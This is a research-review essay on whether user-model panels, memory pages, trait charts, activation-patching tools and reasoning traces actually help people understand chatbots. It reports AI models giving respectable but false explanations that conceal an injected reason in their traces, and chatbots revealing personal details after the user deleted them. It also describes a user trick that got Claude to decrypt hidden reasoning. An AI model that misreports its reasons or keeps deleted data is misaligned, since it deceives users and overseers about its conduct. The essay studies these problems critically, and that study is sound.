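A panel that describes the user correctly is a poor reason to trust the chatbot's answers. A chatbot that correctly identifies a user as a woman may give her less detail because of it, and might have given her a fuller answer if it had guessed wrong. If she trusts the chatbot more because the panel is right, she would be trusting it more when its answer is worse.

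### Wrong about the user, right about the model

One man kept getting suggestions for dresses from a chatbot whose panel classed him as female. The panel was wrong about him, but it apparently showed what the chatbot was working from, which helped to explain the suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases, and the panel often matched the chatbot's behaviour even when it was wrong about the participant.

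A display of hidden state should match what the model has inferred, even when the inference is embarrassing. If a designer had filled in the man's gender from his account details to make the panel describe him more accurately, it would have read "male" while the chatbot kept recommending dresses, and he would have lost his best clue to the reason for the recommendations.

The match between the panel's reading and the dress suggestions still doesn't prove that one explains the other. Something in the conversation could have led separately to both. A user who can only watch the panel can't tell, because each message changes many things at once.

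The controls let users test whether an inference affects the chatbot's answer. The man can pin his gender to male, leave his messages unchanged and have the chatbot reply again. If the dresses disappear, he has learned that this representation can change the answer. He has also seen what another user might have received, which his panel alone would not have shown him. The student who asked about universities could run a similar test by retyping the request without the remark about volunteering, but this would remove real information about the student's interests as well as the clue to race. A control can in principle change the inferred race without removing that information.

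Such an experiment has weaknesses. As in the causal tests, a strong push may have an effect that the chatbot's ordinary guess would not. Chen and colleagues assumed that the model represents the four attributes independently. If it associates wealth with education, changing one could change the other without the user noticing. If decoding is random, a careful user would have to try each setting several times.

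The study doesn't show whether participants learned to predict any of this. They answered one question about whether replies had changed as they expected after they used the controls, but people can easily feel afterwards that they expected a change. In a better test, participants would write down how a reply will change before they press the button, then do the same for a new request without the panel. Most of the 19 participants came from science or technology backgrounds, 16 were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before, so they may have been unusually ready to treat the controls as an experiment. The study is good evidence that people can find surprising biases with such a tool, but it can't show how often other users would find them or whether those users would draw the right conclusions.

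Viégas and Wattenberg presented TalkTuner at a 2025 workshop, where some participants objected that certain probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that simple displays can obscure a complex system. According to Weaver, the meeting's proposals included testing on real conversations and giving people access to the traits that systems infer about them.

### What memory pages list

Users of commercial chatbots are more likely to see a memory page, which lists short notes the product has saved about them. The page shows stored text, whereas TalkTuner's panel shows a reading of the model's activations.

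In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries saved by ChatGPT. The entries came from 80 users in the United States and Europe who requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. In 96 per cent of cases, the user's message contained no explicit request such as "remember" or "save", so ChatGPT had started the entry on its own.

Most entries stayed close to what people had written. Dash and colleagues classed 84 per cent as directly grounded in the user's text, based on shared words. They also used GPT-4o as a judge, and it rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user may have been shopping for someone else.

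About 28 per cent of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 per cent contained psychological information, most often about what the user wanted. One note recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Dash and colleagues describe an OpenAI policy of not saving sensitive details such as health information unless the user asks, yet 35 per cent of participants had notes containing health information. The figures for personal data are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the notes into these legal categories and agreed with human readers only 74 per cent of the time.

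### What memory pages leave out

A product's memory page may not show everything the product has kept about a user. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested five products by creating accounts for invented people with 83 personal attributes, ranging from age to medical history. They chose unusual values that a chatbot was unlikely to get right from general knowledge. After conversations that mentioned the attributes without asking the chatbot to remember them, they opened the memory page, asked what the chatbot remembered about the user, then asked about the attributes one by one. They kept saved memory on and the chatbots' access to past conversations off. The table gives the number of attributes, out of 83, that each method revealed.

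| Product | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |

On average, the specific questions revealed about 18 more attributes than the memory page did. Only Claude's page listed as many attributes as the questions revealed, but Claude mentioned just five in reply to a general question. Copilot's page was empty after these ordinary conversations but listed 33 attributes when the conversations included phrases such as "remember this". A user who saw the empty page could easily have concluded that Copilot had kept nothing.

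Deleting the notes did not always remove the information. After the researchers had deleted everything they could, direct questions brought out personal details at a rate of 26.7 per cent for ChatGPT, 23.8 per cent for Copilot, 13.4 per cent for Replika, 0.6 per cent for Claude and zero for Gemini, although less direct prompts got a few details out of Gemini. ChatGPT, for example, could still reveal that one invented person had ulcerative colitis. These results describe the products in June and July 2026, and memory features change often.

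Even a complete list of notes would omit the new guesses that the model makes from each conversation, such as the one about the man who talked about clothing design. Users would need something like TalkTuner's panel to see those.

### What users believe about memory

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about chatbot memory, with ChatGPT as the main example. Some thought memory lasted for only one conversation. Others believed the company added their chats to the model's training data, where other users might eventually be able to access them. A third group, often people with some technical knowledge, described a system that picks out important points and stores them separately, which is closest to how saved notes work. Many admitted they didn't know how memory worked,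 including one who did AI research.

People's beliefs about what happens to their messages affect what they reveal. Someone who expects each new chat to start from nothing may mention an illness without realizing it could affect later chats. Someone who believes that every message becomes training data may withhold details that would have improved the answer. A memory page could correct both beliefs, but only if people look at it. One participant had switched memory on and never opened the page.

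Several interviewees wanted more than a list. One complained that ChatGPT tells users when it has updated a memory but not which memories it has used in a reply. Others wanted to see what the system had inferred about them and how confident it was, and to be able to delete the inference. One doubted that deleting a note on the screen removed it from the company's database. The interviews couldn't verify this, but Jarin and colleagues later found that deleted details could still appear in replies.

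Controlling what a chatbot stores is different from controlling when it uses that information. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, describes a role-play in which a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a fear of thunder that the chatbot remembered the user having. The memory may well have been accurate, and the user may have been glad to have it stored, but the chatbot brought it up at the wrong moment. A list of memories would not have shown the user that this could happen.

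Zhang and colleagues suggest adding footnotes that identify the memories behind each reply. A company could do part of this reliably, since its software can record which memories it inserted into the prompt. The record would show what the model received, but not whether a particular memory changed the answer. To find that out, the user would have to delete the memory and ask again, which works only if deletion really removes it.

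## Displays of a chatbot's behavioural tendencies

Even without stored notes about its user, a chatbot can behave unexpectedly, because its replies also depend on its own tendencies. The instruction "be supportive" might produce a chatbot that comforts people or one that agrees with their bad ideas. The dashboard that Viégas and Wattenberg proposed would show these tendencies as the system model, alongside the user model that TalkTuner shows. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have built two such displays, one that previews a chatbot's traits while a user designs it and one that tracks them during a conversation.

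### Predicting the traits of a new chatbot

In a 2025 study, Karny and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States to write a system prompt for a companion chatbot that would give emotional support through difficult times. Participants then predicted the chatbot's behaviour on eight scales, such as flattering to honest and funny to serious. Next, 42 of them saw a chart of the trait scores for their prompt, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the companion and could rewrite the prompt.

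The chart is a sunburst, a ring of wedges that reach further outwards as a score rises. An inner ring colours desirable traits green, potentially harmful ones red and neutral ones grey. Each end of a scale has its own wedge, so the eight scales give 16 traits. No participant's prompt produced a score on the toxic side, so predictions could be compared with scores on only 15 traits.

On average, the predictions differed significantly from the scores for eleven of them. The table gives the size of each error as d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values vary. Psychologists often call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

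| Prediction | Traits and size of error (d) |
|---|---|
| Too high | Encouraging 1.19, casual 1.06, honest 1.06, funny 1.04, truthful 0.98, empathetic 0.74, antisocial 0.23 |
| Too low | Serious 1.82, flattering 0.42, formal 0.35, respectful under 0.3 |
| No clear error | Unempathetic, social, hallucinatory, discouraging |

Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias, because people overestimated the good traits and underestimated the bad ones. The table only partly fits that description, since the largest error concerned seriousness, which is neutral, and people slightly underestimated respect, a good trait. Some of the eleven errors are also the same error counted twice, because a person who overestimates how funny a chatbot will be will also underestimate how serious it will be. Apart from empathy, the large errors about good traits involve honesty, truthfulness and encouragement,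 whose scores had done worst in validation, so some of the gap may come from faulty scores.

The predictions are also hard to compare with the scores because the two used different scales. Participants marked a point from 0 to 10 between two opposites, and the researchers converted it to a distance from the middle, so an 8 towards "honest" became 0.6. The scores were fractions of the researchers' most extreme score, which participants had no way of knowing. Their predictions still rose and fell with the scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Participants evidently had a fair idea of which prompts would make a chatbot more empathetic, but misjudged the level.

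### More trust and the same designs

Participants made their predictions before the chart appeared and did not repeat them afterwards, so the study can't show whether the chart improved predictions. Karny and colleagues found no sign that the chart changed what people did. People wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt with the chart and 1.58 without it. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages and ended up with chatbots that had similar scores. The chart didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, either.

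Users still rated the display's helpfulness at 5.98 and their wish to use it again at 6.05 on seven-point scales. They also trusted their chatbot more at the end than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13, d = 0.46).

The difference in trust is weaker evidence than it looks. The group that saw the chart had already reported slightly more trust beforehand, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trust comparison was also the only one of ten in the questionnaire to reach statistical significance, and it did so narrowly.

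Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, concludes in MIT's *3 Questions* (2026) that "transparency alone is not enough". The task may also have given people little reason to revise, since most sensible prompts would produce an acceptable emotional-support chatbot. Rewriting a prompt erased the conversation so far, and some participants already found ten minutes too short. The chart also didn't show which words in a prompt had caused a score. One participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that it was not a priority, and then received false information. The chart's warning seems to have been right, but the participant still had to guess how to fix the prompt.

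### A chart that follows the conversation

The 2025 chart described a chatbot before its first message. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, tested a version with six traits that changes as the conversation goes on. They randomly assigned 246 people to one of three panels beside the chat window:

- The control group (81 people) saw a list of the six traits with definitions.
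- The static group (85 people) saw a sunburst calculated from the system prompt, which never changed.
- The live group (80 people) saw a sunburst that the software recalculated after every turn, with a drift panel below it.

The drift panel plots one trait at a time, with a dot for each turn placed between the trait and its opposite. Clicking an earlier dot brings back the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the matching message. After each turn, the software finds the trait whose score has changed most. It makes the message, the dot and the wedge pulse, and prints "Behavioral Swing" and the trait's name in the chat.

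These cues compare only neighbouring turns, so they can miss a slow change. Suppose flattery rose by 3 points on each of ten turns while another trait moved by 5 each time. The software would flag the other trait on every turn, even though flattery would have risen by 30 points in total. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest describing changes over the whole conversation.

Each participant had two sessions. Nobody saw a sunburst in the first, so the researchers could account for differences in people's ability to judge a chatbot. They introduced the three panels in the second. One session used an assistant persona that was formal and obedient, and the other used a role-play persona that was bold, independent and willing to play any character. The order of the personas varied between participants.

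In both sessions, people read the system prompt, rated the six traits from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. To calculate each person's error, the researchers divided the ratings by ten and compared them with the trait scores, so a rating of +8 for a trait that scored 0.2 was off by 0.6.

### Errors with and without a display

In the first session, chatting made people's ratings of the chatbot less accurate. Before the chat, their ratings differed from the starting scores by an average of 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-play persona. Afterwards, their new ratings differed from the same scores by 0.63 and 0.71. Changes in the chatbot's behaviour don't explain this, because the errors were similar (0.64 and 0.69) when the new ratings were compared with the average score over the conversation. People also chose the correct side of a scale, such as toxic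 or respectful, only about 52 per cent of the time.

In simulations by Karny and colleagues, a message shifted the role-play persona's scores by 0.25 on average and the assistant's by 0.23. They suggest that the persona was harder to judge partly because its scores moved more, but people probably would not notice so small a difference.

In the second session, people with either sunburst had smaller errors than the control group. A negative d in the table means a smaller error.

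| Rating | Reference | Either display compared with none (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Starting scores | −0.49 |
| After the chat | Starting scores | −0.34 |
| After the chat | Final scores | −0.35 |
| After the chat | Average over the conversation | −0.36 |

These effects are modest. With a d of −0.36, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the display had no effect.

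The live display did better than the static one only when users' answers were compared with the average score over the conversation (d = −0.32). The researchers regard this average as the best match for their question, which was about the whole chat. The live group did no better at matching the final scores, even though only its display showed them. Displays helped mainly with the role-play persona. The researchers planned their comparisons in advance but did not preregister the trial, and only one of several results significantly favoured the live display.

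The control group's confidence in their ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 on a seven-point scale, and their trust in it rose by 0.27, with no such increases among people who had a display. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display restrained overconfidence. It may have, but the rise in the control group's confidence was only just significant, and a rise in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than a clear difference between them. The trust results are also the opposite of those from 2025, when people with the chart ended up trusting their chatbot more.

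### One set of scores for display and reference

The scores that drew the sunburst also served as the correct answers, so people could reduce their rating error just by copying the chart.

The procedure made it easy for participants to copy their answers from the sunburst. In the second session, the sunburst was beside the form on which people predicted the traits, and the largest effect appeared there. On the later form, which was part of the chat page, people rated the "activation level" of each trait. A participant who found the chatbot warm but saw a short empathy wedge could reasonably have thought they were meant to rate the wedge.

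Karny and colleagues reply that copying would not have been enough, because users had to integrate readings over a whole conversation. This is partly convincing, since the sunburst never showed the average and people in the live group had to form an impression from many changing charts. Another result counts against copying. People who copied the last live chart would have chosen the correct side of nearly every scale, yet neither display improved people's choice of side.

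Averaging the readings doesn't help if the scores don't accurately describe the chatbot. The reply shows that the task required more than reading off one number, but not whether the numbers describe the chatbot's behaviour, which is what users would want to know.

More cautious ratings could also explain why errors shrank even though people got no better at choosing the correct side. Suppose two traits have scores of +0.2 and −0.2. One person rates both at +0.8 and has an error of 0.82. Another rates both at +0.3 and has an error of 0.36. Both people choose the correct side for only one trait, so the second knows no more about the chatbot than the first. A sunburst with mostly short wedges might encourage people to choose ratings closer to zero. Comparing how extreme the ratings were in each group could test this.

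The results without a display also have two possible explanations. People may be poor judges of chatbots, or the scores may be a poor guide to the replies. If the scores were a poor guide, people who judged by the replies would disagree with them, however many replies they read. The errors would look the same in both cases, though it is hard to believe that people could spend ten minutes with a formal, obedient assistant and have little idea whether it was toxic or respectful.

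The researchers warn that a company could make its chatbot look safer by lowering the flattery scores shown on the chart. If a trial like this one used the same altered scores as its reference, it would count the deceived users as well informed.

### Kind replies and a negative empathy score

One participant in the 2026 trial, P224, read the chatbot's replies as kind while the chatbot's empathy score stayed negative. The trial's measure treats the score as correct and a rating of "empathetic" as an error. P224 may have been wrong, since a chatbot can use pleasant words and still ignore what a person is feeling. The score would have been useful if it had detected this.

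The score could also be wrong about the replies. The software calculates it from the activations at the end of the user's message, before the chatbot has written its answer, so it may miss whatever makes the answer kind.

Another possible cause is that the formula for the score doesn't subtract a neutral baseline, so zero may not mark neutral behaviour. Suppose very understanding replies average −1 along the empathy vector and detached ones average −5. A chatbot at −2 is closer to the understanding replies, but its score is negative, so the chart would draw a wedge for "unempathetic". Rescaling would change the wedge's length but leave it on the wrong side. The researchers' validation wouldn't reveal this, because a straight line fits the scores equally well wherever zero lies.

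To find out who was right about the replies, researchers could ask several people who can't see the scores to read the conversation and rate each reply's empathy. The test would need many conversations, since one may be unusual. If the raters agreed with one another and with P224, the chart gave a false impression of the replies, whatever it measured inside the model. The ratings would also show the score at which people find replies neither warm nor cold, which is where zero belongs.

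The designers might answer that the score reveals a tendency the replies don't yet show. Researchers could test this claim about later behaviour by choosing conversations that raters find equally kind but that have different empathy scores. They would add the same next message to each, such as the user saying that their father has just died, and ask people who don't know the scores to judge the chatbot's answers. If the answers were colder in the conversations with low scores, the chart would have shown P224 a tendency that the earlier replies didn't.

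A new trial could use such ratings as its reference and show some participants a chart from another person's conversation. If these participants judged their chatbot as well as those with the correct chart did, any benefit would not come from the chart's content.

### Changing a model's state with PatchLens

P224 could watch the empathy score but could not alter the activations behind it to see whether the replies changed. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching tool that lets people without AI training try this kind of experiment, though they test effects on the model's next word instead of its traits. The tool runs in a web browser and connects to remote computers, so people can use it with large open models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

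PatchLens displays a grid with a row for each token of the user's prompt and a column for each layer of the model. Each cell shows the word, or piece of a word, that the model would come closest to predicting if processing stopped at that point. This technique is called the logit lens. It takes the matrix W that the model normally uses to turn its last layer's activations into a score for every possible token, and applies it to the activations h from an earlier layer:

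token scores = W · h

Early layers often give words that have little to do with the answer, and later layers settle on the final prediction. A word in a cell shows what the activations resemble, but the model may not use that information.

PatchLens lets a user test whether a vector of activations affects the model's prediction. The user enters two prompts that differ in one detail. For example, both can be sentences that break off just before naming a landmark's city, one about the Eiffel Tower and the other about the Colosseum. The model continues the first with "Paris" and the second with "Rome". The user clicks the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 and sees a list of words with "France" first and "Paris" third. The user then drags the cell onto the Colosseum grid at the same layer. PatchLens reruns the Colosseum prompt with that one vector replaced, and the prediction changes to "Paris".

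Researchers call this activation patching. In this example it shows that the activations from one cell carry enough information to change the answer. The conclusion applies to one layer, one position and one pair of prompts, and the same information may exist elsewhere in the model.

The design grew out of a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens by running code. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, entered word pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wasn't sure how to draw firm conclusions from such a result. Others wanted to test whether the model used what the lens showed, so Lincroft and colleagues added patching.

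### What people learned from PatchLens

To test the tool, Lincroft and colleagues assigned 32 people to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that runs the much smaller model GPT-2 and illustrates its parts. None of the 61 participants had a formal background in AI. Both groups then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how chatbots produce text. The correct choice for one was that a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is newly generated text that does not come from a record of the model's internal steps.

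The PatchLens group got 7.44 questions right on average, and the Transformer Explainer group got 8.66. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. PatchLens may therefore have taught people less, and it is unlikely to have taught them much more. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned. One question favoured Transformer Explainer, because three of its four answer options, including the correct one, mentioned the model's weights, a term that the PatchLens lessons did not use. Without that question, the gap narrows to 0.91.

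PatchLens users nevertheless rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. Their self-ratings were higher than their accuracy on six of the nine topics, compared with one in the other group. One of the PatchLens users' weakest topics was the difference between a model sounding confident and being correct. The comparisons between self-ratings and accuracy are rough because they convert a five-point rating into a percentage, but they are a reason not to judge such a tool by how well people think they understand.

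The groups differed more clearly in what they tried. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many adapted the tutorial's examples. One example asked about a favourite colour that the user had supposedly mentioned earlier, to show that the model has no information about the user beyond the prompt. One participant asked instead for their mother's name, adding "I told you yesterday." The difference may be partly because Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already running, while PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt.

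PatchLens users reported somewhat less mental effort than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. Eleven PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with three Transformer Explainer users, while three mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with 13. One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging cells and didn't think it had worked. Researchers treat an unchanged answer as a result, because it shows that the patched activations were not enough to change the prediction, but a beginner can't easily tell it from a broken tool or a badly chosen prompt.

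Lincroft and colleagues did not test whether people used chatbots better afterwards, and the studies they cite have mixed results on whether such teaching helps. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on how a model works and its limits did not stop people from accepting ChatGPT's wrong recommendations and led them to ignore more of the right ones. But Clerc and colleagues found that students judged a chatbot's responses more accurately after a two-hour workshop.

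## Reasoning text shown in full, summarised or withheld

A reasoning trace is ordinary text, so people can read it without knowing about layers or vectors. Before recommending universities to the student, a chatbot might write several paragraphs that restate the request, compare costs and climates, and reject some options. How much of this text the student sees depends on what the company running the model releases and how the app presents it.

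### From the model to the screen

The model writes the trace before the answer, and a special marker separates the two. Like everything else in the sequence, the trace can influence the tokens that follow. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for app developers, Claude uses this text to restate the question, check intermediate results, try approaches and abandon those that don't work.

An unedited reasoning trace can be as incomplete as an explanation the chatbot gives after answering, because nothing makes the model write down what influenced its answer. The trace may also contain sentences that have no effect on the answer.

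The company may then filter the trace. *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace but used redacted blocks for some content. Readers who see such a block know that something is missing but can't tell what it is.

Companies often have a model summarise the reasoning trace. Anthropic uses a different model for this, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. The summary therefore can't have influenced the answer, although the trace could have. A summary can omit an important sentence and, like any model output, can add claims that weren't in the source.

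In an example from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the model is asked for the capital of France. The summary of its reasoning mentions the city's history and culture and includes the line "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm", but the answer only names the capital. A reader can't tell whether the original reasoning included the idea of a longer answer and the model then rejected it, or whether the summariser added the idea.

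Finally, the app can stream the text as it arrives, fold it away under a heading or fetch it when the user asks. Streaming lets a user notice a misunderstanding and stop the model early, but a summary of unfinished reasoning may describe an approach that the model later abandons. Folded text is easy to ignore. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that a "very small" share of people read the thoughts in the Gemini app.

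A reasoning summary can be empty even when the model has reasoned. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists several reasons: the request was simple, the app developer had switched summaries off, or the reasoning involved images. Faults can also cause missing summaries. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply described missing summaries as known and expected for some requests, particularly those that gave the model tools. Another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned empty summaries at one length setting while the other settings still worked.

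### What four companies show

App developers use these models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The table shows what each company's API returned in late 2026. Developers decide how much of that output their users see.

| Company | What the API returns | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary | On request |
| Google | A summary | On request |
| Anthropic | A summary | On request for newer models, by default for older ones |
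| DeepSeek | The full trace | Beside the answer, in thinking mode |

OpenAI's guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, says the company does not expose raw reasoning, and some app developers must verify their organisation before they can get summaries. Anthropic has no setting that returns raw reasoning, and several of its newer models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a separate field for the reasoning alongside the answer field.

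OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can also send an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the app returns with the next message so that the model can continue from it. An app may therefore store an entire trace that neither it nor the user can read. The companies report the trace's length because they charge for it. In one of Google's examples, a short logic puzzle took 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 for the answer.

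OpenAI withheld raw traces from the start. When it released its o1 models in 2024, ChatGPT displayed only a reworked version of their reasoning. Anthropic and Google used to show more. Anthropic returned the full trace for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, switched to summaries with Claude 4, and since Claude Opus 4.7 has returned no reasoning text unless the app developer asks for it. Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries. DeepSeek still returns the full trace, and in older documentation it told users that they could "view, display, and distill" it.

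OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw trace, but OpenAI advises against showing it to end users and says its hosted models won't return raw traces for now.

### Reasons and objections

The reason companies explain most fully for summarising or withholding reasoning is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to collect reasoning from advanced models. A model trained on this text can gain abilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Encryption alone did not prevent this, because a user could edit earlier messages in a conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic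 now checks for such edits on all accounts using its newest models and on new accounts using several others.

Anthropic also says that traces can contain private information, which a shared or leaked transcript might expose. On some models, only the account that created a trace, or a linked account, can now use it.

OpenAI has given commercial and safety reasons for not showing reasoning in full. Willison reports in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the company cited competitive advantage in 2024. He takes this to mean that it did not want rivals to train on its work. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see reasoning only in summary "for safety". Google's Kilpatrick called the switch to summaries "purely cosmetic" and said that hiding long thoughts made the Gemini app cleaner.

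These reasons can hold even if a hidden trace would explain the answer poorly. A rival wants text that leads a model to correct answers, which can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe what happened inside the model that wrote it.

App developers object to summarised or withheld traces because they need the full trace to find out what went wrong. Willison, who builds software with language models, called it "a big step backwards" to hide key details of how a model had handled a complex prompt. If an app books a hotel for the wrong day, the trace might show that the model read 3/4 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April. The developer could then change the prompt and see whether the error disappears. A summary might include only that the model checked the date. Even a trace that doesn't fully explain the error can help the developer if it suggests something to try.

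Researchers can only test reasoning text that they can see. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, left out closed models for this reason. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, also used open models, and say that whether their findings apply to Claude or ChatGPT is an open question. As a result, the best evidence about reasoning text comes from models whose reasoning text anyone can read, while many people use products that show summaries.

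*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* points out that people often treat a reasoning trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, despite evidence that it isn't one. If that is right, publishing raw traces would give users more text but not necessarily a better explanation.

### What a trace reveals about the answer

For the 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions and, when a model used a hint, checked whether its trace mentioned it. The traces did not always do so. The models are old now, but the test shows why the absence of an influence from a trace is only weak evidence that it didn't affect the answer.

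Hao and colleagues instead tested whether something that does appear in a trace affects the answer. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, for example Albert Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace telling the model to leave that item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself.

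Some of the inserted sentences gave a hostile reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, while others gave a mild one, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. Another language model judged whether the reply gave the inserted reason as the answering model's own. Each model answered each request 100 times under each condition.

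| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual item in the list, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Usual item in the list, hostile reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Usual item in the list, mild reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Follow-up reply gave the hostile reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Follow-up reply gave the mild reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

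The inserted sentences clearly changed the answers. When the models explained the omission, they rarely gave the hostile reason and usually gave a more respectable one, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

Some of the percentages for follow-up replies may be too low. According to one part of the paper, the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but according to another, they asked it in all 30,000 cases. If they asked it every time, many replies had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 left out the usual item in 56.4 per cent of cases with a mild reason, so its reported 35.3 per cent would be about 63 per cent of the omissions. For the hostile reason, the same correction would raise its figure only from about 5 to 7 per cent, so the main finding stands.

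The user gets a false explanation. Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, but a simpler possibility is that hatred of humans is an unlikely continuation after a polite question about Einstein. That would also fit the higher figures for the mild reason.

The experiment suggests that reading the trace is a better way to understand an answer than asking the chatbot afterwards. The trace contained the real reason for leaving out Einstein, which the later explanation usually hid. A user shown only a summary would have seen that reason only if the summariser had kept it. In some products, the model has no access to its earlier reasoning when a user asks about it. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive the reasoning from earlier turns, so their explanations have to be reconstructions.

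But the inserted sentences were blunt orders, and an ordinary sentence in a trace may affect the answer much less. Hao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models corrected errors in their reasoning without showing the correction, or answered without using their traces. A sentence in a trace may therefore have caused the answer, but the user still has to test whether it did.

Users can at least check what a trace says about their own request. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave six models requests for haiku on subjects such as quarks and antibiotics, and altered each model's internal state to represent a different subject. When the researchers had the models quote the request, all six gave the wrong subject. A user who saw that mistake in a trace would recognise it without knowing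 how the model works.

### Which sentence led to which

Even if a trace contains everything that influenced the answer, the reader still has to work out which parts mattered. Levy and colleagues tested how well people do this, using traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote for 15 simple arithmetic problems. People read a trace up to a marked sentence, then chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it.

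To mark the answers, the researchers needed to know which sentence really had an influence. They established this by counterfactual measurement:

1. They split the trace into sentences and chose one as the target.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and kept all the others.
3. They had the model write the target sentence again. The model always took the most probable token, so chance could not change the result.
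4. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had an influence, and 8 or more meant that it did not. The researchers discarded the cases in between.

In symbols, sentence c influences the target sentence t if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c).

Here q is the problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The researchers checked 200 of the similarity ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

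One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the earlier sentence it depends on is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that remark is removed, the model starts planning what to find first instead of writing the target. Many readers would choose the earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem, but the model still writes the target when that sentence is removed, probably because the figures are also in the problem itself.

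Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions. Each question had one right option and showed how the target sentence would begin if that option were missing. On average, people were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The highest score was 48 per cent. People who took longer did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background or previous experience of reasoning traces.

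Agreement between readers did not reliably indicate the right answer either. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence. That sentence was right 40 per cent of the time according to the paper's results section, or 42 per cent according to its abstract. Of the two figures, only 40 per cent gives a whole number of right answers out of 25, which is ten.

People were right 37.8 per cent of the time with DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 per cent with Qwen3-32B's. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that readers were applying a consistent idea of how one sentence leads to another, rather than guessing, and that this idea didn't fit the model.

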